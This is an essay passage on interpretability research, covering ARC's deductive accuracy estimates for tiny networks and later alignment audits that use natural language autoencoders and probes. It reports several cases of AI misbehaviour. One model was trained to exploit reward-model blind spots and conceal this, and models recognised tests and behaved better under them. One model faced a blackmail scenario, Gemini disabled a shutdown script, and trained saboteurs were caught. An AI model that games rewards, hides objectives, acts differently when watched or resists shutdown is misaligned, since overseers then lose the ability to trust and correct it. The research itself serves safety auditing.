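The researchers therefore judge explanations by a different standard. An explanation must produce a *deductive estimate* of the network's accuracy, meaning one derived from the weights without assuming that the network's behaviour on some inputs is typical of the rest. The crudest such estimate is 10%, because the network chooses among ten positions, and a better explanation should produce a more accurate one.

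A single neuron shows how this can work. Suppose it computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent random numbers from the same bell curve as before. The sum inside the brackets also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of such a quantity after clipping the negative half is

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

That calculation took two squares, a square root and a division. Sampling would instead mean running the neuron on random inputs and averaging the results. With N samples, the typical error is about 2.9/√N, which is 0.29 for 100 samples. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 85,000 samples.

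With a second neuron, the next layer may also depend on how often both neurons are active at once. If the second neuron's weights are 4 and −3, its input is independent of the first neuron's, and both are active a quarter of the time. With weights of −3 and −4 they are never active together, and with 3 and 4 each is active whenever the other is, which is half of the time. The second neuron's average activation is 1.99 in all three cases, but its correlation with the first neuron differs. An estimator can calculate this correlation from the weights too. In a trained network with many steps, the number of correlations grows and the activations no longer follow bell curves, so the calculation soon needs approximations.

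The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), by Eric Neyman, counts an approximation as good enough if it is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. If one run's result has variance V, the average of N runs has an expected squared error of V/N. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every kind of network has a deductive estimator that meets this standard for any amount of computation, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights.

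Each run of the 432-parameter network takes 2,880 multiplications and is either right or wrong, so V = 0.953 · 0.047, or about 0.045. A hundred runs take 288,000 multiplications, which a laptop does in a moment, and are enough to estimate the network's accuracy to within about two percentage points. To match sampling, a deductive method has to estimate the accuracy as precisely with the same amount of arithmetic. The Alignment Research Center has posed this as an open challenge and would regard success as a major research breakthrough. Since a single estimate might be right by luck, the challenge scores a method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, so that each copy has a different accuracy.

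Someone could cheat by writing the answer into the explanation. The Alignment Research Center rules this out by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, such as its average output when part of the input is fixed. A short explanation can't list all those answers in advance.

A deductive estimator may not generalise from examples, even when every example agrees. Suppose a network reads 20 binary digits and returns a number, and a rough argument from its weights puts the average output at 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would suggest an average of about 1. The deductive estimate is 100 divided by the 1,048,576 possible inputs, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the argument so far connects those 100 inputs to the others. This is far too low if the network always returns 1. Neyman answers that such a network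 must have some structure that makes it always return 1, and that the estimator should reach the right number by learning that structure. The rule is meant for safety, since a network could behave well on every input that anyone samples and still behave badly on others.

Unlike a compact proof, a deductive estimate can treat leftover errors as unrelated until someone points out a pattern. People reason this way when they say that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody had proved when the Alignment Research Center used the example. The center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports a deductive estimate for the small network that Gross and colleagues studied, which returns the largest of several numbers. The estimate was much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

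### Counting surprise

An estimate can beat sampling and still leave out much of what there is to know. For full understanding, the center uses a second measure called *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The first term counts every fact the explanation uses that could have turned out otherwise, so a long list of special cases makes it large. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still looks to someone who knows those facts, and it is large when the explanation is vague.

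The center's worked example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but its output is always TRUE.

| What the explanation uses | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
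| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs has an even chance of giving TRUE, and all of them do. An OR gate gives TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, so knowing about the final gate takes one bit and more than halves the surprise. The third row adds 15 facts about where the NOT gates are and hardly improves the total. But those facts are needed for the last row, in which every gate in the top half has its opposite in the bottom half. The two halves therefore always give opposite answers, so one of them is always TRUE.

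The third row describes someone partway through explaining a network. Each of the five neuron formulas relies on weights that happened to be close to 1, −1 or 0, and these coincidences count towards the first term. The formulas do little to reduce the second term until they lead to an estimate of the accuracy, but they may be necessary steps towards an explanation that does reduce it.

For the 10-parameter network, the explanation's total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the coefficients in four regions, and 22 for finding them almost equal in the other two. The Alignment Research Center calls an explanation full when its total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Training probably had to tune those two pairs of coefficients to be almost equal, so 40 bits seems about right. But the number of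 regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a region-by-region account of a longer network would soon need more bits than the weights contain.

The measure also treats lookup tables sensibly. A table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, because no other explanation is much shorter. When the network follows a rule, though, the table is far longer than the rule. The comparison with optimisation is awkward because nobody knows exactly how many bits of selection a training run applies. For the 10-parameter network, the center concludes only that the two numbers plausibly match.

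### What two readers found

*AlgZoo* invited others to try, and two readers did. In the comments, the first described four neurons (N1, N6, N7 and N8) using only the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how many steps ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance in what these neurons pass on, and about 95% in some subsets of cases. The reader said this was far from a complete explanation by the center's standard. It didn't cover most of the other neurons or show how the network keeps track of where the second-largest number was.

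The second reader, Martin Keane, worked on that missing part. Keane set every number in the list to zero except the two largest, which raised the network's accuracy to 100% and made its behaviour easier to follow. As the network processes the list, its activations move along a spiral, and the output weights convert the angle on that spiral into a position in the list. Keane called this a "phase wheel". A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Switching off almost any neuron badly damaged the accuracy, so all 16 seem to contribute.

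Hilton asked whether Keane could turn the argument into an estimate of the accuracy. That would mean deducing correlations from the weights rather than observing them, as Keane had mostly done, but Hilton thought Keane was getting close. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step and found that this pattern is quite stable. Once the pattern is known, every step is linear, so all the steps can be combined into a single table of weights. There are 90 tables, one for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy.

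Hilton set the goal before either reader started, though someone could fairly complain that it keeps moving. Keane's account explains how the network stores a position and reads it out, which is more than researchers know about most circuits in language models. But Keane's own experiment shows why the goal matters. If the network is always right when the other eight numbers are zero, then its errors on ordinary lists come from those eight numbers. An account of how the network handles two numbers doesn't show how often the other eight cause errors, so explaining its 95.3% accuracy requires averaging over all ten.

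### Random networks first

The center's main results so far are about untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies stacks of MLP layers with random weights and random inputs. Its method extends the calculation for a single neuron. It uses the averages and correlations of the inputs to calculate those of the first layer's activations, then continues layer by layer to the output, without running the network on any input. Averages and correlations are the first terms in a series of numbers called *cumulants*, whose later terms measure departures from a bell curve. Because the activations don't exactly follow bell curves, the method tracks some of these later terms too. Tracking more of them takes more computation but gives a better estimate of the average output.

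For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling across compute budgets that differ by a factor of ten million, in some cases matching its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues also proved that for a fixed number of layers, the advantage grows in proportion to the width, though the proof assumes a smoother nonlinearity than ReLU. Doing less arithmetic often didn't save time, because the researchers made no serious attempt to make the programs run fast.

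This result doesn't explain the 432-parameter network, which is trained and recurrent. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can matter a lot, and a method that tracks only the low-order ones will miss them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, as the network acquires structure, and the center expects this to be much harder. Neyman expected even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because using the same weights at every step allows structure to build up.

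In 2026 the Alignment Research Center also opened a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random MLPs. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, says that the published methods break down as networks get deeper and that estimates for trained networks are "remarkably hard". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, a co-author of the paper on random MLPs, writes that the center needs to find the structure that training creates and feed it into an estimator, but that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about the same small networks on 31 August 2026, Hilton still described matching sampling as surprisingly difficult.

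### Are tiny networks harder to read?

A 16-neuron network may be a poor guide to larger ones, because it has too few neurons for each to do a simple job. Cammarata found that smaller versions of an image classifier had coarser neurons, and Keane found that almost every neuron in the 16-neuron network matters to the result. A large language model could find the second-largest number with many neurons that each do something recognisable. If so, the failure to label 11 neurons in the small network is only weak evidence that neurons in a large model can't be labelled.

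The work on random networks gives this objection some mathematical support. With L hidden layers of n neurons, and cumulants up to order K, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to

(L/n)^K

For four layers of 256 neurons, L/n is 1/64, so each extra order should shrink the error a lot. Unrolled over its ten steps, the 432-parameter network resembles ten layers of 16 neurons, which makes L/n 0.625. At the third order the expression is still 0.24, compared with about 0.000004 for the wide network. The conjecture is about random weights that differ from layer to layer, so it doesn't strictly apply to this network, but the reason behind it probably does: thousands of small influences average out in a wide layer but not in a narrow one.

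So a small network can be harder to explain per neuron than a larger one, and I do not expect the difficulty to grow linearly with size up to models with billions of parameters.

Large networks may still be hard to explain. Width helps only with influences that have no pattern, and training creates many patterns. A language model also contains far more structure than a network that ranks ten numbers, and some of its circuits may be as cramped as this one. The objection is strongest against treating AlgZoo as evidence about whether neurons can have readable labels. It is weaker against the center's main point, that accurate descriptions of neurons don't together explain how well the network performs.

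### An estimate that nobody can read

Even if someone met the challenge with a program that takes in the 432 weights and returns 95.3%, it isn't obvious that anybody would then understand the network. The Alignment Research Center accepts this and says it is after "a non-human understanding". Its explanations would be written in a formal language for an algorithm to read. They might be as long as the network itself and might mean nothing to a person. Hilton says the approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps shouldn't be called interpretability. However, Hilton also offers the matching sampling principle in *Low probability estimation* as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability.

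The estimator arguably counts as understanding because it would support the predictions people want from an explanation. It has to work for many questions about the network, including ones nobody chose in advance, and it can't do this by extrapolating from examples. Someone who has read Keane's description of the phase wheel can picture what the network does but can't predict how accurate it will be after a small change to its weights.

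The estimates for random MLPs are excellent, but they don't describe parts with roles, because a random network has no such parts. A method can therefore beat sampling without providing the kind of mechanistic explanation that Kaplan and Craver describe. The center treats matching sampling as an easier target than full understanding, which also requires the explanation to be short in the sense of surprise accounting. Winer admits that the center has no precise definition of "mechanistic", only a rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles what someone has already seen. The rule excludes sampling, but a method that follows it may not help anyone repair the network or build a better one. For the two smallest networks, the analysis that produced the estimates also showed the researchers how to write more accurate networks by hand.

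## An audit for a hidden objective, and what safety analysis needs

Checking a language model for safety is usually a vaguer problem than estimating its accuracy. The model may be pursuing something its developers didn't intend, and the people checking it don't know what that might be. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues built a practice case. One group trained a model to have a secret objective, and other groups investigated the model without knowing the objective.

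### A model that plays to its grader

The practice model is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose objective is to favour whatever it believes a reward model would score highly. A *reward model* is a second network that companies often use when turning a language model into an assistant. It scores the assistant's answers, and the company trains the assistant to score higher. Reward models have blind spots, so an assistant can raise its score by exploiting them without becoming more helpful, and the practice model does this deliberately.

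*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained. The model first learned from text that included made-up documents about a nonexistent paper from the University of Oxford. The fictional paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, while others could hurt someone, such as disliking recommendations to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to find the single reason behind all the odd behaviour, not just a symptom such as chocolate in an omelette.

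In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that several teams worked out what was wrong and that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. It is hard to tell from his account how much the tools added. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success in the earlier versions of this game depended crucially on access to the training data. A team that can search that data may not need to look inside the model.

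Automated auditors give a clearer answer because researchers can run the same audit many times with different tools. The agents introduced in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) could find the hidden objective using a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one trained on text without the made-up documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

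Plain search was also very effective. In the 2026 experiments, agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, apparently because they expected bad behaviour to come from the later stages and looked there. But the game is unusually easy to solve by search, whereas a real model could pick up an unwanted objective from very rare data, or from training that never described the objective in words.

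### Putting an activation into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find the objective without the data. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns a network's whole activation vector at one layer and one token into a few paragraphs of text, and then turns the text back into a vector. Two modified copies of the language model do the work. The *verbaliser* receives the vector h in place of a word and writes a description. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original, and the score is

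share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A description that told the reconstructor nothing would score 0. The researchers first taught both copies with summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable, and the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To test for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

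A bigger problem is that the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has just read, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. The descriptions are more reliable about themes than details. For instance, one description of a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers look for repeated claims. They can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar check for the claims an auditor cares about, which concern what the model is trying to do.

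An NLA also describes only what the residual stream contains at one point. It doesn't model what any component computes, and it can't show which part of the vector led to which phrase. Since the verbaliser is a full language model, it might add inferences of its own.

For the audit, the researchers trained an NLA on generic text that excluded the Oxford documents, but they initialized it with the weights of the audited model, which had been trained on those documents. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and, in some runs, use the NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model had learned that its quirks exploited documented flaws in reward models.

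According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, auditors with an NLA but no training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, ran the NLA over the answer and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the recipes to everything else. It didn't reliably help auditors in any configuration.

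So the NLA provided something that neither questioning nor data search had, which earlier tools had not reliably done. The success rate is still low, and the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. A real auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't know which layer to choose.

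### Is a known trait active now?

An auditor might want to know whether a previously described trait is active in a model now, what undescribed traits the model has, why it did a particular thing, or whether it would ever do something on untested inputs. These questions need quite different explanations.

Detecting a known trait needs the least. The standard tool is a *linear probe*, which takes an activation vector h and computes

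probability of trait = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe doesn't explain anything. It is one direction in the activations, chosen because it separates the examples.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could do better. They built detectors for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They trained the detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to list synonyms for words in a dangerous-sounding text. They expected a detector built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

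Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.999. The best single feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A further experiment suggests one reason. The researchers trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the probes' scores by only 0.002 on the same scale for familiar test data, but by 0.048 for unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mostly in unusual cases.

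The comparison isn't entirely fair to the autoencoder, because its readable features had exposed a flaw in the data (only the harmless examples contained questions), and fixing this presumably helped the probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also expose such flaws, and that adding autoencoder-based probes to the usual ones gave no consistent gain across many datasets. Smith and colleagues also note that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect list of features would make a poor detector. Whatever the reason the probe did better, their team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

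Most newer comparisons have had similar results, including the one between readable neurons and trained classifiers for harmful text. Even NLAs don't always outperform simpler methods. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalisers to answer questions about activations, a model that had only been trained to recover the preceding text from an activation often did about as well and took less computation to train.

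A model of one component is enough to detect a known trait, and is often more than is needed. The detector has to work on the inputs it will receive in use, but its users don't need to know how the trait arises or how the rest of the network uses it. Getting reliable labels is the hard part. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post from DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a lie detector that works only when the model's reasoning includes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception.

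Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a known trait, but researchers lack good labels for when it occurs. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Models sometimes write down that they suspect a test, but they can also suspect one without writing it down. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. The NLA's descriptions did, including "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

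To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of testing if any of the 50 descriptions referred to testing. Anthropic reports that this was true of 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% from ordinary conversations.

Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested the measure by changing things that should affect the belief. Rewriting test prompts to sound more natural lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven tests. Adding an activation vector for "this is a test" raised it, and subtracting the vector lowered it, including on tests where the model never voiced suspicion.

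This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages mean little. If the NLA mentioned testing by mistake on one token in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly counted as aware with 50 tokens per transcript, and about 39% with 500. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly said it was being tested, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

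### What unknown trait is present?

Readable descriptions are much more useful when nobody has thought to label a trait, because a probe can't find it then. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the user had mentioned vodka, but that doesn't seem to have caused the switch. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model was about to switch to and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

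The model seemed to be guessing the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and then found training data of this kind. The NLA's descriptions led to evidence that a person could check without trusting the NLA.

Individual descriptions were enough for this because the researchers needed a good hint, not an account of the circuit. Labels for neurons or features could also provide hints, although in the hidden-objective game they described the behavior the objective produced and not the objective itself. A less specific search needs a tool with broader coverage, because a tool can provide only the hints that its vocabulary and choice of layer allow.

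An audit that finds no hidden objective is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that would find it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. One unsuccessful search lowers that probability only to 8.6%. Ten would lower it to about 2%, but only if the searches were independent. Searches that use the same layer and the same kind of auditor tend to miss the same things.

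Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to conceal it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Anthropic has also released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours in 14 categories, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on more than one hidden behaviour. Models that were better trained not to confess were harder to audit. Researchers implanted all of these traits deliberately, and a trait that arises by itself during training may leave different traces.

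### Why did the model do this?

Sometimes auditors already know what a model did and want to know whether it meant any harm. In another test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

The model might have decided to deceive the user about the tool, or it might have worked out the answer in advance and hardly used the tool's result. The NLA descriptions did refer to deception, and a monitor that searched them for alarming words would have looked no further. But these references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, and earlier descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before calling the tool. The researchers therefore concluded that it was registering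 a discrepancy and hadn't planned to mislead anyone.

They then made an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, and that attention at the final answer favoured this early result over the tool's output. To settle the matter, the researchers needed the order of the steps and the connections between them, which labels for the early and late features would not have given them. They therefore had to compose the parts, at least for this one prompt. Such a graph can have large gaps where its error nodes are, but it only has to cover the input in dispute.

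A change to the model's activations can also test a proposed reason. In a toy experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions showed a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers edited a description so that even numbers were "penalised" instead of "rewarded", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference Δ to the activation at a single token:

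h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector of the same size had less effect. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it probably changed something the model used in choosing, and didn't merely push it towards a word. The result is fragile, however. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

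Some questions about motive can be answered without looking inside the model. DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first, although its behaviour looked like an attempt at self-preservation. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Changing the instruction was a causal test, and it took far less work than finding a circuit. This test would be less convincing for a model that had detected that it was under investigation and could choose to comply for that reason.

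### Can a behaviour be ruled out?

Ordinary testing can limit how often a model misbehaves on inputs like the tests. If a model passes n random tests without a single failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate on such inputs is below about

3 / n

After a million tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in a million, which would still allow 300 failures a day in a service that handles 100 million daily requests. The limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass all million tests.

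An explanation could do better in principle, because it might show that no part of the network produces the behaviour, but it would have to cover nearly everything the network does. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older dialogue between researchers, a sceptic estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 would need to account for about 99% of its performance. GPT-3.5 had roughly 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured against a baseline that predicts words from simple frequencies. An explanation that reached 90% might therefore leave out everything that made GPT-4 more capable, or more dangerous, than much weaker models.

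The other side replied that GPT-4's advantage probably lies in a few crucial places, so a researcher could study those without explaining the rest. That would help a researcher who knows where to look, but it would make ruling out a behaviour harder, since the behaviour could sit in a small unexplained part and barely affect the average.

Partial coverage of a model's concepts would still be useful for monitoring. Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with DeepMind's Neel Nanda describes a hope of detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. A guarantee would need to cover the missed concepts as well.

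Interpreting every part wouldn't be enough either. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that interpretability doesn't compose. A programmer can understand transistors, the processor built from them, the compiler that runs on it and the code that trains a neural network, and still not understand the trained network. Similarly, checking that every logic gate in a computer works correctly does almost nothing to prevent the program from behaving maliciously. Wentworth was objecting to plans such as hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each. Nanda's worry about neurons that are dangerous only in combination is a special case of this problem.

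The best reply to Wentworth's argument is that engineers build enormous systems out of understandable parts, and these systems often stay understandable because people choose how the parts fit together. Wentworth doesn't deny this, but argues that the central problem is getting from understanding the parts to understanding the whole, and that labelling more parts doesn't solve it. Engineers can also limit how their parts affect one another. Ordinary training doesn't impose such limits, though sparse training is meant to.

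Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that the explanation people hope for exists. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that a large model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, nobody would need such a large model. A summary also has to drop rare cases, where many of the risks are. Hendrycks recommends working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather patterns rather than molecules, and finding patterns of activity across many neurons that researchers can measure and change directly.

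The argument about size is a strong objection to seeking a short explanation of everything a model does, but a much weaker one to seeking short explanations of particular behaviours, such as curve detection and modular addition. A library can also be useful to people who will never know everything in it. But these replies don't answer the point about rare cases. Even the curve detectors had unexplained exceptions, and someone who wants to rule out a behaviour can't ignore those. Hendrycks's own alternative has the same difficulty, because a direction that tracks honesty on the examples researchers tried may not track it on others.

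Paul Christiano proposes dropping the requirement that a person be able to read the explanation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who is again executive director of the Alignment Research Center, describes a plan to find explanations automatically, use them to predict how a model will behave on new kinds of input, and then train against the bad behaviour they predict. Suppose a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Its training record would look perfectly honest, but an explanation of that record would have to include the role of the belief. An estimator could then work out what happens when the belief changes. The deductive estimates described earlier are meant to do this.

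This plan directly addresses inputs nobody has tried, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have explained almost every surprising pattern they have found. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour itself, so an automatic search could keep up with training. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not, and he gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

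One objection is that the center can't yet do this for a network with 432 parameters. Christiano thinks large models differ from small ones in quantity and not in kind, but the second assumption is about quantity. Another difficulty is that users of a machine-readable explanation would have to trust the procedure that found it and turned it into a prediction, because they couldn't tell for themselves if the explanation had left something out.

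### Useful results or full understanding

Researchers also disagree about what to work on while nobody can rule anything out. DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first. The hidden-objective audit is one of its examples.

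In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's checks of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on existing safety tests had fallen to zero, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the vector from a simple comparison of activations, and sparse autoencoders didn't produce a better one, despite years of work on finding clean concept directions.

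DeepMind's team thinks it would have learned this sooner if it had measured usefulness from the start. It spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they had to be for any purpose. The same criticism can fairly be made of much of the work on component models. A tool can keep improving on the fit test, by lowering its reconstruction error, without becoming more useful for anything else.

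One commenter on the post objected that nobody can plan important discoveries this way. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and would have found less if they had pursued only what looked useful within ten years. The team partly agrees and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but it expects enough of them to do so anyway because many researchers enjoy that work most.

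Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, gives a different argument for deeper understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which often reveals that several assumptions were wrong at once. Subtracting a vector from Sonnet 4.5 exposed some bad behaviour, but we can't tell from the 8% how much remained hidden, or whether the same method will work on the next model.

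Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can replace activations with ones simulated from explanations, or scramble whatever a circuit supposedly doesn't need, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao sees this as plenty of room for progress and hopes to reach a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. A sceptic could equally take the zeros as a sign that the goal is out of reach.

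The most serious reply to Gao came from a commenter who asked what full understanding would mean. No person can hold all the details of a large model in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't help much, because a perfect answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network would overturn it. Looser arguments are vulnerable to *self-repair*, in which other components compensate for one that a researcher has removed, so an important component can look unimportant. The commenter still wanted people to pursue the ambitious work, mainly because it may produce new tools and is more likely to apply to future systems.

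Another commenter thought pragmatic tools would help only up to a point. If developers use a detector to decide which models to keep or how to train them, they favour models on which the detector fails. A deeper account might show where a behaviour comes from, so that developers could correct the cause instead of training against the detector. The language-switching case is a small example, since the researchers traced the fault to particular training data. They used a hint from an NLA and didn't need a circuit, which suggests that finding a cause sometimes takes much less than full understanding.

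Amodei wants something like a brain scan for AI, a routine examination with a high chance of finding deception, power-seeking and other faults before a company releases a model. Hendrycks replies that the comparison supports the view opposing Amodei's, since a real brain scan shows which areas are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. On that reading, NLAs are closer to a brain scan than circuits are, because they describe what a model's activations contain without showing how the model produced them. In his essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. In the company's May 2026 test, auditors who had NLAs but not the training data missed the hidden objective at least 85% of the time.
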